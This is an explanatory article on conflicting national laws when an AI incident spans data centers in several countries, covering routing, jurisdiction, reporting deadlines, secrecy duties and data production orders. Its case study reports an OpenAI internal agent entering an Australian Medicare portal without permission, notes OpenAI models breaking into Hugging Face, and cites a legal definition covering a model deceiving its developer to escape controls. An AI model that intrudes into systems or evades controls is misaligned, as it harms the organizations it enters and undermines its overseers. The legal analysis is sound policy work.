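# Conflict of laws when an AI incident spans data centers in several countries

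## How one AI system comes under several countries' laws

Conflict of laws is the branch of law that deals with cases involving more than one country. Lawyers developed it mostly for private disputes, such as those over a contract signed in one country and broken in another. A related problem arises between governments and companies during an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside the control of its operator, the company that runs it. Large AI systems run on computers in several countries, so several governments may have authority over the same operator at once. One may order it to hand over the system's records while another orders it to switch the system off. Such orders carry penalties for disobeying and often fall due within hours or days, long before any court decides who pays compensation.

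### Where the parts of the system are

The core of a modern AI system is its model weights, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in a set of files. Anyone with a copy of these files can run the model, and a large operator keeps copies in many data centers. Specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), use the weights to produce answers, a step called inference. Other software checks logins, picks a data center for each request and logs what happened. A few employees hold the credentials to change or switch off any of this. The data center often belongs to a company other than the operator.

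An AI system may process a user's request in another country. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs inference by default in any available geography and charges customers 10 percent more to keep it in the United States, according to its documentation page *Data residency*. *HACO* (2026), a paper on spreading AI work across regions, surveys cloud platforms' options. Microsoft's Azure lets a customer choose a single region, a wider zone such as the EU, or the whole world. Amazon's Bedrock has similar options, and its logs show which region ran a request. Google's global option does not disclose the region, so a customer using it could not tell a regulator which country a request ran in.

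The choice of data center usually depends on spare capacity. *SageServe* (2025), a design for this kind of routing, sends interactive requests to a region where the model's computers are using less than 70 percent of their available memory. Distance matters little because an AI request often takes seconds or tens of seconds to complete, and *SkyWalker* (2025), another routing design, treats the trip to a second region as a small fraction of that time. As a result, two questions that the same person asks a minute apart can run in different countries.

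Traffic is therefore the easiest thing to move. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon advised customers to migrate to other regions and direct traffic away from both countries, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware later reported that the machines remained in place, with months of repairs ahead. Operators also cannot set up replacements at will. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists power, cooling, network delay and reliability as limits on where computing can go.

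Copying the weights to a new country should take only hours on a fast connection, but running them there requires free chips of a suitable kind. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and when faults hit its service in August and September 2025, each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware (InfoQ, 2025). A hurried move to unfamiliar machines could cause a second malfunction.

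Logs may be stored in a different country from the one where the computing took place. Anthropic's customers can choose where inference runs for each request, but they can choose only the United States for storage, so the record of an answer computed abroad can end up there. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten countries or regions where eligible organizations can store content, but only three where they can also keep inference: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Even for those customers, login checks, routing and analytics may run elsewhere. An operator can copy most logs across a border within hours if the law allows it, but it cannot quickly rebuild a service so that every record stays in one country.

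Control is harder to divide than either traffic or storage. Cloud engineers distinguish the data plane, the machines that do a service's work, from the control plane, the software that creates, changes and deletes those machines. *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) explains that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud unit, keeps its regions independent of one another, with some exceptions. One is the control plane for identities and permissions, which runs in a single American region for all of the company's ordinary commercial regions. If that region fails, servers already running elsewhere keep running, but their owners may be unable to change who has access to them. *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, a later guide from AWS re:Post, places the region in Northern Virginia and advises customers to create emergency administrator accounts beforehand and lock the credentials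 in a vault, since creating the accounts during a crisis would depend on the Virginia region.

The staff who run an AI system can also be far from its machines. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on frontier models for "sovereign AI", describes a small team that maintains computers on several continents. The team separated its routing computers from its GPU clusters and left out network routes toward countries where sensitive data must not go, so that a configuration mistake cannot send the data there. An operator with a design like this can close off a country quickly, while one without it must first find every hidden dependency. AWS warns that all parts of an application must move between regions together, that data copied with a delay may be lost, and that customers need to practice the move to know it will work.

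Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud gives an idea of what thorough separation costs. It opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 and represents an investment of €7.8 billion, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026). AWS's *Design approach* describes separate billing, identity and domain-name systems, and staff who live in the EU. AWS designed the cloud to operate indefinitely if its connection to the rest of the world breaks. A company would have to build this kind of separation before an incident. The cloud's ultimate parent is still an American company.

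### Who may give orders

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. The *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential American summary of foreign relations law from 2018, divides it into three kinds, as Ryngaert (2021) explains in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*: making law that applies to persons, property or conduct, applying that law through courts or tribunals, and compelling people to comply. Each kind has different limits. A parliament can pass a rule about computers abroad, and a court at home can find that a company broke it, but the police cannot cross the border to unplug the machines.

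This last limit is well established. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. It also left states wide freedom, within their own territory, to apply their laws to acts abroad. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a paper by European and Chinese lawyers, finds that the ban on enforcement abroad still holds unless the other state consents, but that the freedom to legislate has narrowed, so a state now needs a link to whatever it regulates.

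Territory is the most familiar link between an AI system and a country's laws. A state has authority over the chips, logs and employees within its borders. It may also claim authority over conduct that starts there and ends abroad, or starts abroad and ends there. Van Benthem and colleagues see problems with relying on the place where processing starts, because cloud systems split work among servers in several countries and a company can choose its location to suit itself. They observe growing emphasis on the place where the results appear. AI routing strengthens their case, since the place of processing may depend only on which region had free memory at that moment.

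Nationality is another basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the operator's home state can claim jurisdiction over the operator even if every relevant computer is overseas. The home state of the data center's owner has a similar claim over that owner.

The third ground is effects. The *Restatement*, in the extract that H2O, an open casebook, reproduces, recognizes authority over conduct that has "a substantial effect" within a state's territory. States accept this most readily in economic law, for example against foreign price-fixing. How large an effect must be is unclear, and van Benthem and colleagues worry that online almost anything can be said to affect almost anything else. For an AI incident with an injured patient, the worry has little force. It has more when a state points only to a general risk to its public. (International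 law knows further grounds, among them the protection of a state's security and of its nationals abroad.)

If an American operator's model, running in Germany, gives a Japanese hospital a dangerous dose recommendation, the United States may claim jurisdiction over the company, Germany over the computers and Japan over the harm. No settled rule ranks these claims. The 2018 *Restatement* requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, but Ryngaert notes that the phrase is left largely undefined. He doubts that every territorial contact should count, giving the example of dollar payments that merely clear through American bank accounts. A request that runs on a German server for four seconds because other regions were busy looks like a similar contact. The 1987 *Restatement* held that customary international law required states to weigh one another's interests and refrain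 from unreasonable claims, whereas the 2018 version treats such restraint as a way of interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that there is too little state practice to establish a customary rule, though he would derive some restraint from general principles such as non-intervention. Courts may also defer out of comity, the practice of giving weight to another state's laws without being bound by them. None of these approaches reliably lifts one of two conflicting orders before the operator's deadline to comply.

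### American companies as a route to computers abroad

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, assembled the broadest public evidence among the works discussed here on how often a data center company's nationality gives a foreign government a claim over the building. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to look for "sovereign compute projects" in 193 countries, and followed up by hand where it found nothing clear. They checked every entry against news articles, government announcements or industry reports. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with recorded investment of $360 billion. They counted a company as running a project if it managed the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

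| Who runs the data center | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but theirs are large and account for almost half of the total value. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and combine it with an outside estimate that 54 percent of world capacity is in the United States. If US companies run 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, the United States has a possible claim, by territory or by nationality, over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 percent of world capacity. Replacing the 48 percent with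 the AI figure of 56 percent raises the result to about 80 percent.

These numbers are rough. The 54 percent comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the biggest cloud companies, and may not hold for computing in general. The search question favored projects with a national purpose. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom, and some planned sites may never open. If American companies turned out to run all of the unidentified share, the 76 percent would become 93. The review also warns that missing Chinese projects could make its global figure too high. Despite these doubts, American companies still account for about three quarters of the investment with a known company behind it.

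The US government can get around the territorial limit on enforcement by ordering an American company, under threat of a penalty at home, to use its control software to stop machines abroad, for example in Norway or Chile. The host country can send inspectors to the data center. Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim over a system from control of it, which also depends on the company's cooperation, and they expect that Washington would have to negotiate such claims with host governments. An incident may not leave time for that. Their review also means that a country cannot keep foreign orders out of a data center just by building it at home.

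### When two orders truly conflict

An operator subject to several countries' laws may still be able to obey all of them. Where one state allows but does not require what another forbids, a company can obey both by following the stricter rule. Ryngaert describes the *Hartford Fire* case of 1993, in which the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to British reinsurance companies that were already subject to British rules. The Court found no conflict between the two countries' laws. Justice Scalia dissented sharply because he thought the majority had given too little weight to British interests.

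A true conflict is narrower: no action available to the operator in time satisfies every order that binds it. Let F be the set of actions technically available before the deadline. Let P1 be the actions that the first order permits, and P2 the actions that the second permits. The conflict is true when the three sets share no element:

F ∩ P1 ∩ P2 = ∅

An "action" here means everything the operator does in all its data centers up to the deadline. Expensive or embarrassing actions still belong to F. Paying the fine for breaking an order does not put an action in P1 or P2. Each additional order adds another set, and checking the sets in pairs is not enough. Suppose one state requires at least one of two backup sites to stay on, a second state orders the first site closed, and a third state orders the other closed. The operator can obey any two of these orders but not all three.

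The intersection can be empty because P1 and P2 have nothing in common. One order says to delete a file and the other says to keep it. Engineering cannot help there, and some authority has to give way. But P1 and P2 may well overlap while the operator has no means of reaching the overlap by the deadline. (If F contains nothing that satisfies even P1, the first order is impossible on its own, and the second government has nothing to do with it.)

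Suppose country A orders an operator to stop its model on all computers in A within six hours, and country B orders it to keep serving a hospital in B without interruption. The orders are compatible as written, since A has not ordered anything to stop in B. Suppose also that making B's data center independent takes 20 hours if it relies on A for logins and spare chips.

| Course of action | Obeys A? | Obeys B? | In F at 6 hours, regions separate | In F at 6 hours, B relies on A | In F at 24 hours, B relies on A |
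|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down everywhere | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave everything running | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop in A, serve the hospital from B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the regions are separate, the operator takes the last course and there is no conflict. If B relies on A, that course is no longer in F, and there is a true conflict even though neither government has changed its order. Extending A's deadline from 6 hours to 24 removes the conflict, but a model that is doing damage in A would continue to do so for the extra 18 hours. A could instead widen P1 by requiring everything except the hospital's traffic to stop at hour six and allowing that traffic to continue until B is ready.

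It matters who knows what is in F. Usually the operator does, and it has a commercial reason to tell a regulator that regions cannot be separated. The operator may also be wrong in good faith, since an untested switch between regions may fail the first time someone tries it. Regional separation helps only with orders that apply by location. When a US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from two Anthropic models, the company disabled both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

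## Duties to report an incident, and limits on what may be said

A government can seldom issue orders during an AI incident until someone reports it. Many laws require companies to report incidents, and one incident can trigger several of them, because some cover AI and others cover personal data or network security.

The European Union has the most layers of rules. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail for the most powerful of these models. The GDPR protects personal data, and the NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in important sectors, including cloud computing and data centers. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones.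 India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, and China's internet regulator have rules for cyber incidents, whether or not they involve AI.

### Who must report, and how fast

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2026 on paper; probably December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
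| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | As under Article 55 | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | August 2025; voluntary |
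| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data | Data protection authority | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours where feasible | May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium-sized and large organizations in listed sectors | National cyber response team or regulator | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; final report a month after that | October 2024, through national laws |
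| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Conclusion or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
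| India, CERT-In directions | Companies, data centers, service providers and government bodies | CERT-In | Noticing a listed incident or hearing of it | 6 hours | June 2022 |
| China, cyber incident reporting measures | Operators of networks in China | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Discovery of an incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | November 2025 |

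In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting a data breach from 72 hours to 96 and removing the requirement to report lesser breaches. The deadline remains 72 hours unless the proposal becomes law.

The thresholds for reporting an incident differ between laws even more than the deadlines do. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's list is narrower. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. China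 classes an incident as "relatively major" if it leaks the personal information of about a million people or causes a direct loss of 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). NIS2 also covers incidents that could have caused severe disruption but did not, so a near miss may fall under European cybersecurity law but not the AI Act.

### The postponed part of the EU AI Act

Article 73 applies most directly to AI incidents, but its start date is confusing. In *AI Act* (2025), a notice accompanying draft guidance on the article, the European Commission told companies to expect the duty from August 2026. In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason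 was that the bodies drafting technical standards had missed their deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The amendment did not postpone Article 73 itself, so the duty to report formally applies, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not apply yet. The more natural reading is that nobody has to report under it yet, because no system counts as high-risk until those rules start. Another part of the amended Act supports this reading. A system already on the market before the new dates comes under the high-risk regime only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An unchanged older system could therefore stay outside the reporting duty well after 2027.

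The amendment also changed who receives some reports. Where one company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the report will usually go to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then pass the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If such a company is American, has its representative in Ireland, and its hiring system harms applicants in Spain, the AI Office must inform Ireland. Spain would have to learn of the harm from other authorities under their general duty to cooperate. Under the original rule, the company would have reported directly to Spain.

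The reporting duty is already in force for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the requirement that these providers "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act requires them to report without undue delay but gives no number of days. The Code of Practice sets the deadlines in the table, and adds an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its end. A company that has not signed the Code must still meet the Act's standard, but it can argue about what "undue delay" means.

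### Different clocks for the same facts

Suppose an American operator's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, copies customer records from a company in India, and some of the customers live in Germany. An engineer notices odd traffic on Monday morning. CERT-In's guidance suggests that its directions cover foreign companies serving Indian users. If they cover the operator, its first report is due that afternoon. The GDPR reporting period starts later, because European data protection authorities treat a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised, and they allow a short investigation first. If the Indian company reaches that point on Wednesday, its notice is due on Saturday. California's reporting period may never start, because nobody is hurt.

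A company can obey all of these duties by reporting to each authority on time, so they are awkward but do not truly conflict. But the report to India records a date by which the operator knew something, and a regulator elsewhere could cite that date to argue that a later notice was late. Lawyers therefore have an incentive to delay the first report until they know what it will imply for the others, though the six-hour deadline leaves little time to work that out.

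The example also shows a weakness of the GDPR and NIS2 when an AI agent causes the damage. Both place the duty to report mainly on the organization whose data or services are affected, on the assumption that the victim will know first. Here the operator has the agent's logs, and the Indian company may not have noticed anything.

Every fixed deadline in the table also depends on what the company knows or believes, and an incident can go unnoticed in its records for months. OpenAI searched its records in 2026 after learning that its agents had entered other organizations' systems. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data and used 7,000 dedicated GPUs, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A company that searched less would have known less and had less to report. Addressing that would take a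 separate duty to monitor, since a shorter deadline would make no difference.

### Early reports that turn out wrong

Short deadlines make some wrong reports inevitable. Six hours after noticing the odd traffic, the operator may believe that outsiders broke in, and three days later it may find that its own agent was responsible. The 24-hour warning under NIS2 must indicate whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act, a question that fits a human intruder better than an agent that nobody told to break in.

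Most of the laws let a company report before it has all the facts. Article 73 of the AI Act allows an incomplete first report. The GDPR lets a controller send information in phases, California lets a developer amend its report, and an operator in China can give the basic facts first and the cause later. The AI Act also provides for fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but for information given to the AI Office, it ties the fine to replies to a request. The risk is therefore greater when the authority asks follow-up questions and the company answers with more certainty than it has.

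A company may also worry that a first report looks like a confession. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. NIS2 provides that notifying does not in itself increase liability. Neither assurance binds a prosecutor in another country who obtains the report. An operator can limit the damage by marking each statement as confirmed or suspected, and by sending any correction to every authority that received the earlier version. Otherwise, Indian and German authorities may act on different accounts of the same event.

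### When another authority or a contract demands silence

Secrecy duties come from several sources, and many are narrower than they first appear. In the United States, a court that issues a warrant for a customer's data can also forbid the company to reveal the warrant. Such an order typically keeps the existence of the investigation secret. The company can still tell a European regulator that its system malfunctioned and whom it harmed, provided it leaves out the warrant. It can therefore comply with both the court and the regulator unless the regulator asks directly whether the police are involved.

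An order to conceal the incident itself is harder to accommodate. If a security agency in one country forbids an operator to tell anyone what happened, and another country's law requires notice within 72 hours, the two duties conflict. A vague report might satisfy both if the notice law accepts a few lines at first. The agency could also warn the other government through its own channels, but this would not usually discharge the operator's own duty to report.

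China's 2021 rules on security flaws can conflict with a foreign reporting duty late in the reporting process. They forbid people who discover an unpublished flaw in a network product from giving the details to foreign organizations or individuals, except the product's maker. Suppose an operator's staff in China trace an incident to a flaw in another company's software, and the operator must also report under NIS2. The operator can give the 24-hour warning without describing the flaw, and probably the 72-hour notice too, since that concentrates on severity and impact. The final report, however, has to describe the likely root cause or type of threat. The operator then has about a month to get the details published, persuade the maker to report them, or find a description general enough to be acceptable in both countries.

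A confidentiality clause in a contract does not normally excuse a company from a law that binds it, and under CERT-In's guidance, parties cannot transfer or waive the duty to report. Many confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, but this exception does not cover voluntary warnings. An operator that owes no duty to an affected government may therefore need its customer's permission to warn that government, which is one practical argument for making such warnings a legal requirement.

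Some countries also have blocking statutes, which forbid companies from giving information to foreign authorities outside agreed channels. These laws can apply to documents attached to an incident report as well as to answers to a formal demand.

### Who can grant a delay

Several laws allow a delay, though usually in telling the public or the people affected rather than the authorities. Under the GDPR, EU or national law may restrict a controller's duty to inform individuals of a serious breach, for instance to protect a criminal investigation. The provision that permits this does not cover the 72-hour report to the data protection authority. A controller that misses that deadline must give its reasons, which the authority judges afterwards, and no one grants an extension beforehand.

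NIS2 gives police no general power to postpone a report, but it exempts information whose disclosure would harm an EU member state's essential security interests. An American or Indian agency's wish for secrecy does not qualify on its own, so the agency would have to persuade a European government to treat the matter as a security concern of its own.

Under American securities law, a listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. The US Attorney General can delay disclosure for up to 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then for up to another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances for up to 60 more. A foreign government that wants a delay has to go through the Attorney General. California's law on personal data breaches lets police hold back notices to the people affected.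 SB 53 has no similar clause for reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but it exempts those reports from the state's public records law.

In Australia, the Information Commissioner can extend the deadline for personal data breach notices, or waive the notices, after considering advice from police or the country's signals intelligence agency. The Indian and Chinese rules allow little delay.

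None of these officials can suspend another country's deadline. If the Attorney General delays an American disclosure by 30 days, a report to a German authority is still due in 72 hours. The company's best course is usually to make the German report, explain the American concern and ask the authority to keep the matter confidential, though this protects an investigation only to the extent that the authority can do so.

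### The Medicare portal breach

In 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents entered an Australian government website without permission, and the government did not learn of it for almost three months. The website was the statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme run by Services Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the minister for government services released in parliament.

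| Date, Australian Eastern Standard Time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
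| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 14 September | After the weekend, the team starts to check the claim, and its head alerts other technology executives | 87 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have learned of the incident | 92 |

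(Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California.)

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of harm and no malice, but called the breach unacceptable.

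The review that uncovered the Medicare breach followed another incident, in which two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. UTS (2026), an opinion piece from the University of Technology Sydney, describes that incident, which came to light in July 2026. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, says the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, and acknowledges that the company's response should have been better.

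Of the 92 days, 54 passed before OpenAI's documented record of the breach, 29 between that record and the email, and another nine inside the Australian government. The security team had documented the incident by 12 August and may have found it earlier, so OpenAI waited at least 29 days. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days, but would not have shortened the first 54.

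OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Information Age reported that Kwon now thought it better to give partial information early and to use all the right channels. The company's wish to be accurate was reasonable, but almost a month is a long time for a website's owner not to know about a weakness in it. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

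The choice of address cost less time than the wait, though it could have mattered more in a worse incident. A tip inbox that staff check once a day suits messages from hobbyists and independent researchers. Australia's PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticized the government's own arrangements. Agencies had procedures for malicious cyber activity, but those procedures were poorly suited to recognizing something new. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider consequences early. A technical team can reasonably treat an email about a weak website as routine, and miss that the sender's own AI agent had exploited the weakness. (Agreed criteria for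 raising such an incident to national or international level could help here.)

A company that has promised an agency at home to say nothing cannot assume that its report to a foreign government will stay private. The tabled documents, which run to almost 100 pages, show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. ABC News also obtained OpenAI's original email.

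### Whether any law required earlier notice

On the public facts, no law in the table clearly required the owner of the intruding system to report the incident. Australia had no reporting duty specific to AI. It had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI but abandoned them in favor of existing law, according to UTS. The Privacy Act's notification scheme covers breaches of personal information, and the agent appears to have obtained none. Australian rules for critical infrastructure require some organizations to report cyber incidents within 12 or 72 hours, but those duties fall on whoever is responsible for the affected asset, not on the intruding system's owner.

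California's SB 53 applied to OpenAI as a developer, but the breach caused no death or injury, and there is no sign that it posed a catastrophic risk. If the breach had qualified as a reportable incident, the 15-day deadline, counted from 12 August, would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email. OpenAI would have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 allows to share reports with the federal government and other state bodies. The law does not mention sharing them with foreign bodies. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

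The European duty on general-purpose models comes closest to requiring a report. The Code of Practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report would have been due by 17 August at the latest. But the duty may not have applied, because the agent was internal and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The breach also happened in Australia and may not have been serious enough. Any report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Australian government would have depended on that office to pass it on.

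OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that the decision to notify was at their discretion, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Whether the intrusion itself broke Australian law is a separate question, which Albanese asked a government task force to answer, Pearlman reported.

Some proposals for AI reporting would have missed the breach as well. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests that developers write a structured argument that each frontier system is safe for national security, then report any event that weakens a claim in it within 24 hours of discovering the event. This definition has an advantage over the California and EU lists because it can cover a near miss that hurts nobody. But the proposal applies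 only to systems that the public can already use. Ortega notes that a developer could in principle also write such an argument for a system's internal use, and this extension looks necessary after the Medicare incident.

### Australia's plan for mandatory reporting

On 10 November 2026, Albanese announced that the government had accepted every recommendation of the review and would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behavior, meaning actions that their users did not intend. A new AI safety regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in parliament in 2027, The Express Tribune reported.

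The recommendation is more cautious than the announcement. PM&C advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets neither a rule nor a start date. So in early December 2026, an operator in OpenAI's position would still have no new duty to notify Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome one.

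The deadline is also undecided. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new duty may mirror existing Australian rules with a 72-hour limit. Those rules apply to the organization that suffers an attack or pays a ransom, so the new duty would have to apply instead to the company whose system causes the breach. It would also have to cover internal agents and breaches that involve no personal data, or another case like the Medicare one would fall outside the law.

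A deadline does not ensure a fast report either, as Services Australia's own record shows. Auditors found that it had notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between the 2018–19 and 2024–25 financial years. In 117 cases, or 71 percent, it did so 50 or more days after becoming aware of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29 days is less time than the agency took for most of its own notices. Penalties and a reporting office staffed at all hours may each speed up reporting.

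Australia can pass such a law but cannot enforce it inside the United States. Apparently for this reason, the review recommends that Australia encourage frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in the country "in order to maximise leverage" over them. Partners of both OpenAI and Anthropic are planning large data centers there, which still need official approval. The United States may resist. The Straits Times reports that Australian rules for social media and online news have already angered the Trump administration, and policy experts expect tougher AI laws to add to the strain.

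## Orders to hand over data held in another country

An incident report is the company's own account of what happened. To check it, investigators need the underlying records, such as the log of an AI agent's actions or the account details of the customer who deployed the agent. Those records may be in a country where the investigators have no power to search. Investigators usually get around this with a production order, a court order to hand over specified data, addressed to a company that the court can punish in its own country.

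### Control of the data instead of its location

A search warrant lets police enter a place and take what they find there, so its force ends at the border. A production order requires a person to hand something over. The court must have power over that person, and under American law the person must have "possession, custody or control" of the data. Control, the broadest of the three, covers data held by someone else if the person has a legal right to demand it, and some American courts also accept a practical ability to get it. The test in Canada's Criminal Code is "possession or control", as quoted in a note on recent cases by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

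American prosecutors used this method on banks long before cloud computing. In the early 1980s a grand jury subpoenaed the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held mainly in the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law forbade their release. A court fined the bank $25,000 a day until it complied, and an appeals court upheld the total of $1.825 million in 1984.

The control test is harder to apply inside a corporate group. A parent company can usually obtain its subsidiary's files, since it appoints the subsidiary's directors. A subsidiary cannot give its parent instructions, so a court looks for other signs of control, such as routine access to the files. An AI operator's local sales office may have no access to the logs that investigators want.

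The owner of the data center has the disks, but if the operator encrypts its data and keeps the keys, nobody at the data center can read the data. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (Fekete and Salloum, 2025), an analysis by two Canadian lawyers, describes such encryption tools as removing the data from the provider's possession, custody or control. Investigators then have to go to the operator for the data.

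### From Microsoft Ireland to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. Its American staff could have retrieved them from the United States. Microsoft argued that the warrant amounted to a search in Ireland. The government answered that the disclosure would take place in the United States, because Microsoft would hand over the emails there.

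The lower courts agreed with the government, but in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft. It found no sign that Congress had meant the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the statute behind the warrant, to apply abroad, and it held that the invasion of the customer's privacy would happen in Dublin. The ruling prevented American police from compelling technology companies to produce emails stored in foreign data centers (Woods, 2018, *Litigating Data Sovereignty*).

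The ruling fit Microsoft's system, which kept each customer's emails near the customer's stated home. It made less sense for Google, whose software automatically moved files between countries and sometimes split one file among several countries. Only Google's American staff could retrieve the files, so even Irish authorities could not easily have obtained a file stored in Ireland. In a 2017 Google case, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania declined to follow the appeals court. AI operators that route requests to whichever region has spare capacity resemble Google more than Microsoft.

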